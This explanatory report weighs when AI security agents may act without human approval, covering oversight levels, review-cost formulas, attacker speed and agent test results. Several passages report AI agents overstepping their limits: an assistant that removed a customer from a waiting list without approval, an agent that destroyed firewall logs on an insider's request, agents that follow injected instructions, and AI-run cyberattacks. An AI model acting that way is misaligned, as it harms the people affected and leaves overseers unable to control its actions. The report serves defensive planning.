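# Whether AI agents will be allowed to run security-critical systems on their own, and the costs that favour it

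## What it means for an AI agent to run a security-critical system

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools, unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions. Companies, governments and utilities use agents in cyber security to investigate alerts, lock accounts, install software updates and advise the people who operate infrastructure. Much of that work is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A person often still has to approve an agent's more serious actions.

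Organisations now have to decide which of those approvals to drop. The arguments concern the cost of human review, the speed of attacks, the reliability of agents and who is responsible for mistakes. They are hard to follow without definitions, because vendors, researchers and governments use "autonomous" for quite different arrangements.

### AI agents and security-critical systems

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop of eight stages. Suppose an employee reports typing a password into a fake login page. The agent parses the report (perception), looks up the employee's role and similar past incidents (retrieval), judges whether an attacker now has the password (reasoning) and lists the steps to take (planning). It picks a tool, such as one that resets passwords (action selection), runs it (execution),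 reads whether the reset worked (observation) and checks its own output (reflection), then repeats the loop. Simple agents skip some of these stages. Most of the loop only reads and produces text. The question of approval arises at execution, because that stage changes something in the network.

People give an agent its goal, the conditions that start it, its tools and its access rights. The goal can be loose, leaving the agent to work out the steps itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from allied countries, gives the sample goal "minimise downtime for this server".

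A security-critical system is one whose failure or capture would let an attacker, or the agent itself, harm much else. Logins, firewalls, cryptographic keys, patching, monitoring and plant control all qualify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew up a similar category for government software. Under NIST's *Definition of Critical Software Under Executive Order 14028* (2021), a program is critical if it, or a component it directly depends on, meets any one of five tests:

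- it runs with elevated privilege or manages the privileges of others;
- it has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or to industrial equipment;
- its function is critical to trust;
- it works outside the normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Ordinary products meet these tests. FCW's *NIST defines 'critical software' under the cyber EO* (2021) listed backup tools, operating systems, identity management and the software that protects individual computers. An agent that can lock accounts or rewrite firewall rules also meets them, so it is itself a security-critical system, and anyone who takes it over gains control of everything it controls.

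### Security, safety and the Purdue levels

Security means resisting an adversary, and safety means avoiding physical harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" only in this physical sense, and its examples include dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control. Such places need both, but the two can conflict. Disconnecting a suspicious controller may shut out an intruder, but it may also leave an operator unable to see what is happening in a tank they were keeping from overflowing.

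The distinction roughly follows the one between information technology (IT), which handles data, and operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and substations. NIST also counts building automation and physical access control as OT. It publishes separate security guidance for OT because the performance, reliability and safety requirements differ from those of an office network.

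Engineers commonly map the two with the Purdue model, a hierarchy of levels from the machinery up to the head office. In a town's water utility, the pressure sensors and pump motors are at level 0. The programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that switch the pumps on and off, are at level 1. Level 2 contains the screens and supervisory software that operators use to watch a pumping station, and level 3 contains the site-wide systems, such as the database of past readings. Email, billing and staff accounts are at levels 4 and 5, on the office network.

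The utility runs a security agent on the office network. The agent reads login records, alerts and a copy of data from the pump-control network. The utility could let it take three actions: lock a staff account, isolate an office computer, or change a setting on the pump-control network. According to CISA and its partners, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, and the predictive models that spot failing equipment at levels 0 to 3. The first two actions are confined to the office network, but changing a pump setting affects the plant.

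At 2 a.m., somebody logs in to a maintenance supervisor's account from abroad. An office computer then connects to the pump-control network, and the pressure target at one station begins to climb. The agent might cut off the intruder by locking the account and isolating the computer, but it would have to lower the target to bring the pressure down before a main bursts. If a night operator had in fact raised the pressure to supply firefighters, and the agent mistook this for an attack, lowering it would take water from the hydrants.

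### The operations at issue

The utility's three possible actions come from a longer list. The table runs, roughly, from the least consequential operation to the most.

| Operation | What the agent does | What a mistake can cause | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Ranks alerts and closes those it classes as harmless | A real attack goes unseen | Reopening the alert, if anyone looks |
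| Locking an account | Blocks a user's logins | Someone cannot work, perhaps in an emergency | Unlocking it |
| Isolating a computer | Cuts the machine off from the network | Every service on that machine stops | Reconnecting it |
| Patching | Installs updates, often with a restart | A faulty update disables many machines at once | Rolling back, sometimes by hand at each machine |
| Changing firewall or access rules | Sets which traffic and which users get through | A whole site loses its connection, or an attacker gets one | Restoring the old rules; stolen data stays stolen |
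| Managing keys | Issues, replaces or revokes cryptographic keys | Services stop trusting each other, or an attacker can impersonate them | Reissuing keys everywhere; data whose only key is gone stays unreadable |
| Sending commands to plant equipment | Starts pumps, opens valves, changes settings | Damage, injury or loss of supply | A new command resets the equipment but repairs nothing |

Locking an account and isolating a computer are containment actions, which stop an attack from spreading. They rank low because an administrator can reverse them in minutes. Sorting alerts ranks lowest in direct effect because it changes nothing in the network, but an agent that wrongly closes the alert about the supervisor's account lets the intruder carry on.

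The scale of an action can also change the order. A bad patch on one laptop matters less than a lock on every account in the control room. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage that one wrong or hijacked action can do before someone stops it. It depends as much on how many machines the action can reach as on the kind of action.

### How an agent differs from fixed automation

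Machines took security actions without approval long before language models existed. A response script in a security operations centre (SOC) reads a few fields of an alert and applies a written rule, such as disabling an account after ten failed logins in a minute. Intrusion-blocking systems compare network traffic with patterns of known attacks and drop whatever matches. In an electrical substation, a protective relay measures the current and opens a circuit breaker when it stays above a set limit for a set time. Nobody approves each trip of the relay because the fault would wreck the equipment before a person could respond.

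All of these devices take a narrow, structured input and respond in a way an engineer chose in advance. The engineer can therefore write down and test the conditions under which the device will act. This makes the device predictable, but it can still cause harm. An attacker who learns the failed-login rule can reliably lock out any employee by typing wrong passwords.

An agent can take almost anything as input, including log files, emails, web pages and support tickets. Its model generates the next action from that material instead of looking it up in a rule. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same input does not always produce the same response. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that responses also vary with the other material in the model's context and with changes in the environment. Reducing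 the randomness would not remove these other two sources of variation. A live network rarely repeats a situation exactly, and testers cannot list in advance every text an agent might read. Some of those texts may come from an attacker and contain hidden instructions, which the agent may follow as if they came from its user. This attack, called prompt injection, has no counterpart in a relay that measures only current.

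*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) uses "automation" for systems that execute predefined tasks and "autonomy" for systems that adapt to situations their designers never programmed. In Mayoral-Vilches's example, a conventional web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known signature. An agent can choose a promising part of the site to attack, write and run the attack, and interpret the result. The term "AI" is used for both kinds of system. CISA and its partners even count ladder logic, the hand-written rules inside industrial controllers, as a form of AI that involves no machine learning.

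The reason to use an agent is that it can adapt, so it may cope with an attack that no rule anticipated. It can also reach a goal in a way that nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a small real case. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes made reservations further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. A script with no command for editing waiting lists could not have removed the customer. The agent did so without its user's approval and could not reverse it.

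In practice the two kinds mix. A SOC can limit an agent to a dozen fixed scripts, so that staff know in advance what it could do but not which script it will choose. Much of the dispute is about how far such limits can replace a person's approval.

### Three arrangements for oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. In unattended operation, people learn of the agent's actions afterwards or not at all.

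These arrangements come from general research on automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale that builds on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it presents options, eventually narrowing them to one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

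A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and unattended operation to levels 8 to 10. Oversight on the loop falls around levels 6 and 7, but the scale doesn't specify whether anyone is monitoring the agent when it acts. If the utility's agent locks the supervisor's account at two in the morning and sends a notice, that fits level 7 whether the night shift reads the notice immediately or nobody sees it until eight, though in the second case the operation was unattended.

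Governments have taken up the newer terms. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australian guidance for public bodies calls for oversight either in the loop or on the loop. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which issued the guidance in June, wrote that different uses need different levels of control. Usage still varies. Mayoral-Vilches counts even a review after the event as a human in the loop, reasoning that anyone with a veto is part of the decision. A late veto can still keep a bad report from going out when a system hunts for software flaws, but when a system operates pumps, approval before an action is very different from review after it, and separate terms help.

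Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The water utility could fully automate the first two, with the agent reading every log and explaining every alert, and still have its staff choose and carry out the action. They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who used to investigate intrusions may instead approve the agent's account of them.

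The scale is more useful for describing automation than for predicting what will happen in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in process control, agreed with the human-factors researcher Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that their predictions are often wrong. If an agent works at level 6, a utility knows who may veto its actions but not whether the veto will come in time.

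### Permission for an action, not for a system

An agent's autonomy can mean what it is able to do or what it has authority to do. Shahriar and colleagues separate the two. Their scale measures only authority, with four levels that range from recommendations only to end-to-end execution with little or no human involvement. An assistant near the bottom and an agent at the top may run on the same model. In their survey, defensive agents had less autonomy than offensive ones, often because a person had to approve their actions.

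XBOW, an AI system that finds software flaws, could produce reports on its own but lacked the authority to submit them. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches recounts that their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. They gave the platform's policy on automated tools as the reason.

An organisation can give an agent different levels of authority for different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which ones need approval. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again asked for approval points for riskier activities. The water utility might let its agent lock accounts unattended at night, isolate office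 computers while an analyst watches, and propose pump settings. Only an operator could apply those settings, in line with official advice on OT.

Even permission to "isolate a computer" is too broad. A billing clerk's laptop and the computer engineers use to reach the pumps may both be on the office network, and isolating the second can leave a pumping station without remote support. A small change to a pressure target is also a different action from a large one. A usable permission therefore specifies the operation, the machines or accounts it may affect, and the range of values it may set.

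The agent's access rights then have to match what the company means to authorise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent with permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The company meant to authorise only patching, but the access it granted also let the agent destroy evidence. Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, is meant to prevent this.

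Sorting actions one at a time also has a weakness, because agents can combine permitted steps in sequences nobody foresaw. Suppose the utility's agent locks the account of the operator on call, then isolates the office computer through which a colleague could have taken over. Each step is permitted, reversible and low on the list, but together they leave nobody able to reach the pumps from outside the plant. The utility therefore also has to limit which actions the agent may combine, and how many it may take before a person checks.

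## How review costs and attack speed favour removing human approval

Every check by a person takes time and adds to the water utility's wage bill, so the utility has to decide which of its agent's actions are worth checking. It can compare the cost of a check with the harm the check prevents. For many small actions the cost is greater, which favours letting the agent act alone.

### The calculation for one decision

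Suppose an agent proposes an action. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, and L the loss if it goes ahead anyway. Without review, the expected loss is p·L. A reviewer who catches a share q of the harmful proposals cuts that to (1 − q)·p·L, a saving of q·p·L. In return the organisation pays r, the wage cost of the review, and loses d·t, where d is the expected loss per minute of delay and t is the delay in minutes. Review pays when

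q·p·L > r + d·t

Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.1%), the reviewer catches four in five of those (q = 0.8), a review costs $5, each minute of delay costs $2 and approval takes ten minutes. Each review then costs $25, including $20 for the delay. It saves 0.0008 × L on average, where L is the cost of a harmful action, so it pays only when L is more than $31,250. The table shows how far that threshold moves when one assumption changes.

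| Change to the illustrative figures | Review pays only for losses above |
|---|---|
| None | $31,250 |
| Delay costs nothing | $6,250 |
| One proposal in 10,000 is harmful | $312,500 |
| The reviewer catches one harmful proposal in ten | $250,000 |
| The organisation bears a tenth of the loss | $312,500 |
| The reviewer catches one in ten and the organisation bears a tenth | $2,500,000 |

A better agent makes review less worthwhile, because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch but costs as much as before. A worse reviewer also makes review less worthwhile, but leaves the organisation less safe. People who approve hundreds of harmless proposals tend to look less closely, so the share of mistakes they catch (q) can drop without anyone noticing.

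The formula leaves out the cost of reviewers wrongly rejecting good actions. If an analyst rejects one correct containment action in 200, and each rejection lets an intruder do $1,000 of damage, review costs another $5 per proposal. The formula also uses averages, but a small utility that a single disaster could bankrupt may sensibly review actions that a large company would let through.

### The utility's three actions

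An agent that wrongly locks a billing clerk's account might cost the utility $200 in lost work. With the same figures, reviewing a lock on such an account saves 16 cents on average and costs $25, so the review would lose money even if the delay did no harm. Wrongly isolating the clerk's computer might cost $1,000, which makes a review worth 80 cents.

If mistakenly isolating the computer that engineers use to reach the pumps costs $40,000 in emergency call-outs, a review is worth $32, slightly more than it costs. But an intruder on that computer can also do more harm than one on the clerk's laptop. If each minute of delay costs $50 there instead of $2, the review costs $505 and is worthwhile only if a mistaken isolation would cost more than $631,250. The formula doesn't automatically favour review for important equipment, because the machines on which a mistaken isolation costs most are often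 the ones on which an intruder does most damage.

If a wrong pump setting would cost $2 million, review is worth $1,600, which justifies the wait until delay costs about $160 a minute. Delay during a sudden pressure surge might well cost more. But a relief valve, or a fixed limit in the pump's controller, responds to a surge faster than an operator could and more predictably than the agent would. The utility can therefore still require a person to approve pump settings without relying on that person to react in seconds. A dollar figure is also hard to defend where people may be hurt.

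### What a review costs

A five-minute review costs $5 if the analyst costs the employer $60 an hour. That estimate is reasonable for a large SOC, where analysts go straight from one proposal to the next. A small utility, however, has to keep an analyst on duty around the clock even when there is nothing to review. That takes 8,760 paid hours a year, more than four full-time jobs, and costs about $526,000 at the same rate. If the agent proposes ten actions a day and the analysts have no other work, each review costs $144 and the threshold rises to $205,000.

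Human approval costs less for the pumps than for the office network. The utility already pays an operator to watch the pumps at night, so asking that operator to confirm a setting adds little to the wage bill. The pressure to drop approval is strongest on the office network, where small organisations often have nobody on duty.

Alerts outnumber containment actions and take up much of the work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At five minutes and $5 per alert, analysts there would spend 833 hours and $50,000 to find each alert linked to an attack. Other centres will have different ratios, but even a good filter can still pass on many false alarms. If only one of 10,000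 alerts is real, a filter that is right 99% of the time passes on about 100 false alarms.

Analysts cope by taking shortcuts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely on the scores their tools assign. They also leave some alerts undecided. An agent that closes alerts on its own may therefore replace a blanket rule or no examination at all, and an organisation that compares it with a careful analyst overstates what it would lose by removing human approval.

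An agent that closes alerts can miss a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million on average. Suppose 0.01% of alerts are real and the agent wrongly closes one real alert in ten. The chance that a closure is a mistake is then one in 100,000. If every mistake led to an average breach, a reviewer who caught 80% of them would save $39 per alert, well above the $5 wage cost. If only one mistake in ten led to a breach, because other alerts or defences stopped the attack, the reviewer would save $3.90 per alert, less than the wage cost. An organisation that can't estimate how often mistakes lead to breaches can't tell whether review saves money.

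There is little evidence of actual savings. Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare organisations and so has an interest in the result, writes that St. Luke's University Health Network saves close to 200 analyst hours a month by handing phishing work to software. That is somewhat more than one analyst's time in a network with roughly 25,000 employees, and at $60 an hour it is worth about $12,000 a month. The figure doesn't account for the cost of the software or anything it missed. There is little research to compare it with, since Ndichu and colleagues classed only a small part of their 87 core studies as tests in working security operations centres.

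AI agents also add to analysts' workload. The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) reports that activity by AI agents on customers' systems now gives its analysts 2.5 times as many leads to examine as manual activity does. Much of that activity is legitimate, but it can look like an intrusion. A company that adopts agents to save labour elsewhere may therefore give its security operations centre more to review.

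### How fast intruders move

Delay matters most when an intruder is already inside. In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and passes its access to another, which steals data or encrypts files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, reports that the median time between break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

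No analyst can approve anything in 22 seconds, but that is only the time one group of attackers takes to hand access to another, which may not use it right away. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the hand-off is nearly immediate even if the second group does nothing for an hour. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, which was enough time for a ten-minute approval if someone had spotted the infection.

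Breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and first move onto another machine, is a more useful measure. It is roughly how long a defender has to contain the attack to one computer. In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In a case from its mid-year report, a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. CrowdStrike sells products that respond automatically, so fast attacks help its business. Even so, with an average of 29 minutes, approval within ten minutes could come in time for many intrusions if detection is quick.

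Detection is often slow. Kutscher reports that the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Organisations that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, and waiting ten minutes for approval would add less than 0.1% to that. Such organisations would gain more from having an agent read more of the logs than from letting it act alone. These figures are biased, though, because companies tend to call in investigators for serious incidents. They probably leave out attacks that defenders stopped in the first few minutes, where the speed of approval mattered most.

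The loss per minute also changes during an attack. It is small while an intruder is exploring one laptop and far larger as the intruder nears the backups. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that delete backups and encrypt the storage beneath many virtual machines at once, so that victims must pay or rebuild. A single value of d does not capture this jump. Saving a few minutes just before the jump prevents more loss than saving the same number an hour earlier, but an analyst can rarely tell from an alert when the jump is near.

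Mandiant's advice to defenders makes the volume problem worse. A routine malware alert may now come seconds before a serious attacker gains access, so Kutscher recommends treating such alerts as high priority and cleaning up the infection before the attacker begins working by hand. Overloaded analysts skip these minor alerts, so a SOC that follows the advice has to act on many more of them, and faster, which gives it a strong reason to let software isolate ordinary computers.

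### Attacks run by AI

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system the attackers built that compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch. The system identifies the flaw the patch fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Data on one of its servers pointed to targets among French media, entertainment and education websites.

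Other cases followed a similar course with different amounts of human direction:

- Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, reports an intrusion that the security company Sysdig investigated in May. The attacker broke in through a flaw in a programming notebook, and an AI agent carried out the rest. The attack took less than an hour.
- UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts a campaign in which the operator sent a single instruction over a messaging app. When the first targets looked unpromising, the agent compared how widely other products were used and which attack code was available, then picked a new one.
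- ITPro quotes a Google analyst on criminals who ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours, using several agents on a victim's own cloud servers.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents in late November. Four succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those breached their targets without causing major disruption. The five cases don't give a reliable success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation that blocked an attack may never have learned that an agent was behind it. The count is also unsettled, since two days earlier Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* had described every known attack as successful.

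These agents affect the delay term partly by shortening the time between the steps of an attack. The Swiss agency says that the agents switch methods when defences respond, and Italy's national incident-response team saw them adapt within seconds, The Hacker News reports. They also run many attacks at once, which creates a queue for review. Suppose 60 proposals to isolate a computer reach one analyst together and each takes five minutes. The last decision comes after five hours, and the average wait is about two and a half. At $2 a minute, the average review then costs $305, and the illustrative threshold rises from $31,250 to $381,250. An approval process that can handle a few proposals can therefore fail during a large attack, even if the analyst works as quickly and carefully as before.

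Attackers can afford this volume. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It attributes the low cost to freely available attack software and cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Mistakes also harm attackers less than defenders. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, Otto notes, but an attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails.

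The British agency found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. They included passwords left in shared code and services with no login. Florian Schütz, who heads the Swiss centre, also said that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. Fixing such weaknesses reduces the expected damage from waiting for human approval, without giving a defensive agent new authority. But it takes longer than switching on automatic containment, so an organisation with many old weaknesses may want to do both.

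The evidence is also recent, as most cases of AI running an attack itself come from the second half of 2026. Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of the breaches of 2025. The cases show that such attacks are possible and cheap, but not yet what share of intrusions they make up.

### Which actions need machine speed

The case for speed is strongest for containment, which is easy to reverse and may prevent much larger losses when an intruder is active. If the agent acts at once and an analyst reviews the action afterwards, the organisation still pays the analyst's wages but loses nothing to delay, and a mistake does harm only until the analyst undoes it. An employee locked out by mistake will usually ring the help desk anyway. The case for keeping a human on the loop, reviewing actions after they happen, is therefore strong for ordinary accounts and computers but weak for a machine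 whose loss does harm in the first few minutes.

Critical patches are urgent, but there is still time for a person to approve them. For flaws with public sample attack code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. The Swiss centre wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). A ten-minute approval takes less than 1% of that time. The utility needs somebody available every day, including weekends, and enough time to try the patch on a few machines first, but it doesn't need an agent that installs patches unattended within seconds.

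Faster patching can't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch appeared, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull such an average down, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw. Secret use seems to be growing, though. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025. Until a patch exists, defenders can only limit access or contain the intruder, so these attacks strengthen the case for fast containment more than for fast patching.

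Fast patching also doesn't require an AI agent. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to turn on automatic updates where they can and rank the remaining patches by risk. Automatic updates follow a fixed procedure. An agent is more useful for the patches left over, such as those for old or unusual systems, where somebody has to work out what an update might break, but these are also the patches that most deserve a person's approval.

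Most changes to firewall and access rules can wait. A new rule that lets a supplier into the network serves a business need, and a delay of hours seldom does much harm. Replacing a key that expires next month can wait too. Blocking a hostile address during an attack uses the same firewall, but it is containment and therefore urgent, as is revoking a stolen key.

Automatic containment gives attackers a new way to cause an outage. An attacker who knows that the utility's agent isolates any computer showing signs of infection can plant those signs on every computer in the control room, and the agent will then cause the outage itself. This takes much less access than shutting the computers down directly. The ten-failed-logins rule has the same weakness, but an agent that can choose among several kinds of containment can do wider damage.

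This breaks the formula's assumption that harmful proposals are one-in-a-thousand accidents, because an attacker decides when they happen. If half the proposals during such an attack are harmful, the threshold for review falls to $62.50 and nearly every isolation is worth reviewing. If a SOC demands stronger evidence so that its detector ignores planted signs, the detector may also ignore real ones, because each step of an AI-run attack can look like normal traffic, according to a warning from Italy reported by The Hacker News. Limiting how many computers the agent can isolate without approval helps more. If it may isolate three office computers an hour alone and must ask before a fourth, it still works at full speed against a small intrusion, and an attacker can provoke only a small outage.

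### Losses that fall on outsiders

The organisation that decides whether to review an action doesn't always pay for a mistake. A burst water main can flood shops the utility doesn't own, and stolen records can harm its customers. If the utility bears only a tenth of the loss, a review is worth a tenth as much to it, and its threshold for reviewing an action rises from $31,250 to $312,500 of possible harm. An action that could do $100,000 of harm would then be worth reviewing for the town but not for the utility.

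That calculation assumes the utility bears the whole cost of delay, but a slow response often hurts outsiders too, because the intruder may be after their data. If the utility also bears only a tenth of the $20 delay cost, review costs it $7 and the threshold is $87,500. The utility would still review too little, though by much less, and it would also care too little about containing the attack quickly. Making it pay for both kinds of loss would give it more reason to be both careful and fast, so stricter liability would not always lead to more human approval.

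*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this gap. In the model, firms gain from deploying agents whose work nobody has verified, while part of the risk falls on everyone else. The hidden harm grows with the amount of agent work, the share of it that nobody verifies and how far the agents' aims depart from what people wanted. Liability and insurance make firms willing to spend more on verification. The formula for a single decision gives the same result, because a utility that had to pay for the whole flood would go back to the lower threshold.

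### Verification as the main cost

Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI gets cheaper, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to check its work. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

c = w·f / S

where w is the expert's wage, f is the time until the outcome reveals whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It verifies when c is below its budget for verification. Tasks that pass the first test and fail the second fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm can profit by using agents without checking them.

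For security work, the most useful term is f, the time it takes for an error to come to light. An employee whose account the agent wrongly locked will complain within minutes. A wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until somebody finds the intruder, which took a median of 14 days in Mandiant's cases. By this measure, sorting alerts is one of the hardest operations to verify. But because it changes nothing in the network, an organisation that ranks actions only by their direct effect would probably remove human approval from alert sorting first.

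The formula overstates the difficulty by treating the expert's cost as rising with the whole waiting time, on the reasoning that someone stays responsible for an error until it shows. An analyst can re-examine a sample of closed alerts, taking minutes on each, and can find mistakes the same day, without waiting for an intruder to surface. The model is also theoretical. Its proofs show whether verification rises or falls when wages, experience or budgets change, but not how much verification any real SOC does.

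Another argument is that agents won't become cheap for demanding work, because their costs rise steeply with the length of a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in 2025 that an agent's success rate has something like a half-life. If an agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of 40-hour tasks. It would need 32 attempts on average to complete a 40-hour task. If computing costs an illustrative $10 per hour of work, those attempts would cost $12,800, while a person at $60 an hour would do the job for $2,400.

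Later analysis by Gus Hamilton suggests that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been running. If the failure rate declines by an amount in the middle of the range he found for leading models, the 40-hour task takes between eight and nine attempts and costs about $3,400 in computing. That is much less than the earlier estimate but still more expensive than the person. Newer models can work for longer before failing, which makes longer tasks affordable, but the cost still rises for tasks beyond that length.

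This argument supports the claim about verification more than it contradicts it, because somebody has to check each attempt to learn whether it failed. If a check takes a fifth of the task's length and costs $60 an hour, checking costs $12 for every $10 of computing, however many attempts the task takes. Under Ord's version, verifying the 32 attempts at the 40-hour task costs $15,360, so the agent would not be worth using even if computing were free. Automatic tests can avoid much of this cost where they exist, as they do for some software, but no similar test can show that a network contains no intruder.

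However, most decisions that might need human approval are short. An analyst may need half an hour of reading logs to decide whether to isolate a computer. The eight-hour agent would succeed at such a task about 96% of the time, so it would rarely need to retry. The steep rise in cost therefore favours keeping humans on long investigations, such as tracing an intruder through a whole company over a week, but gives little reason to keep human approval for quick containment actions.

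Human reviewers need training, and junior analysts get it by sorting alerts, which is the work that agents take over first. In a simplified version of the model by Catalini and colleagues, experience settles at the level where new practice replaces what people forget. If agents take over three quarters of the practice and nobody adds training, experience eventually falls by three quarters and verification costs four times as much at the same wage. The straight-line relationship is crude, but a SOC that drops junior work to save money may later get slower and worse reviews. Simulated attacks could replace some of the lost practice, but the comparison should include their cost.

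Firms can also use a second AI to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, so the checking looks better than it is. Even a poor check can be worth its cost. At the same $2 a minute for delay, a second model that costs five cents, takes ten seconds and catches one harmful proposal in ten pays for itself on losses above about $3,800. Because it misses the other nine, the loss above which a human reviewer is worth adding rises only from $31,250 to about $34,700. If the second model caught eight in ten, and the human still caught the same share of the rest, that threshold would rise to $156,250. A firm that assumes its second model catches eight in ten when it catches only one will therefore drop human review for actions with losses between about $34,700 and $156,250, even though the review would be worth its cost.

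## How well AI agents do security work, and how they have failed

Whether human review is worth its cost depends largely on how often an agent proposes harmful actions. Results from tests in 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Some agents classify nearly every alert correctly, while others take a wrong action in most simulated incidents. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work each test leaves to the agent.

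### Investigating alerts

Agents score highest when someone else has gathered the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alerts, half of them triggered by real attacks. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the models only had to interpret it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms.

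*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that help. The test replays four days of recorded logs through a monitoring system and gives the agent one alert at a time. The agent must decide what to search for, then either dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The researchers tried five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

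Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chooses each search based on the results of the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. One design that did this corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

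Tsegai and colleagues then split the job among three agents. The first investigates an alert and gives a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again. On the same model, this arrangement missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same arrangement.

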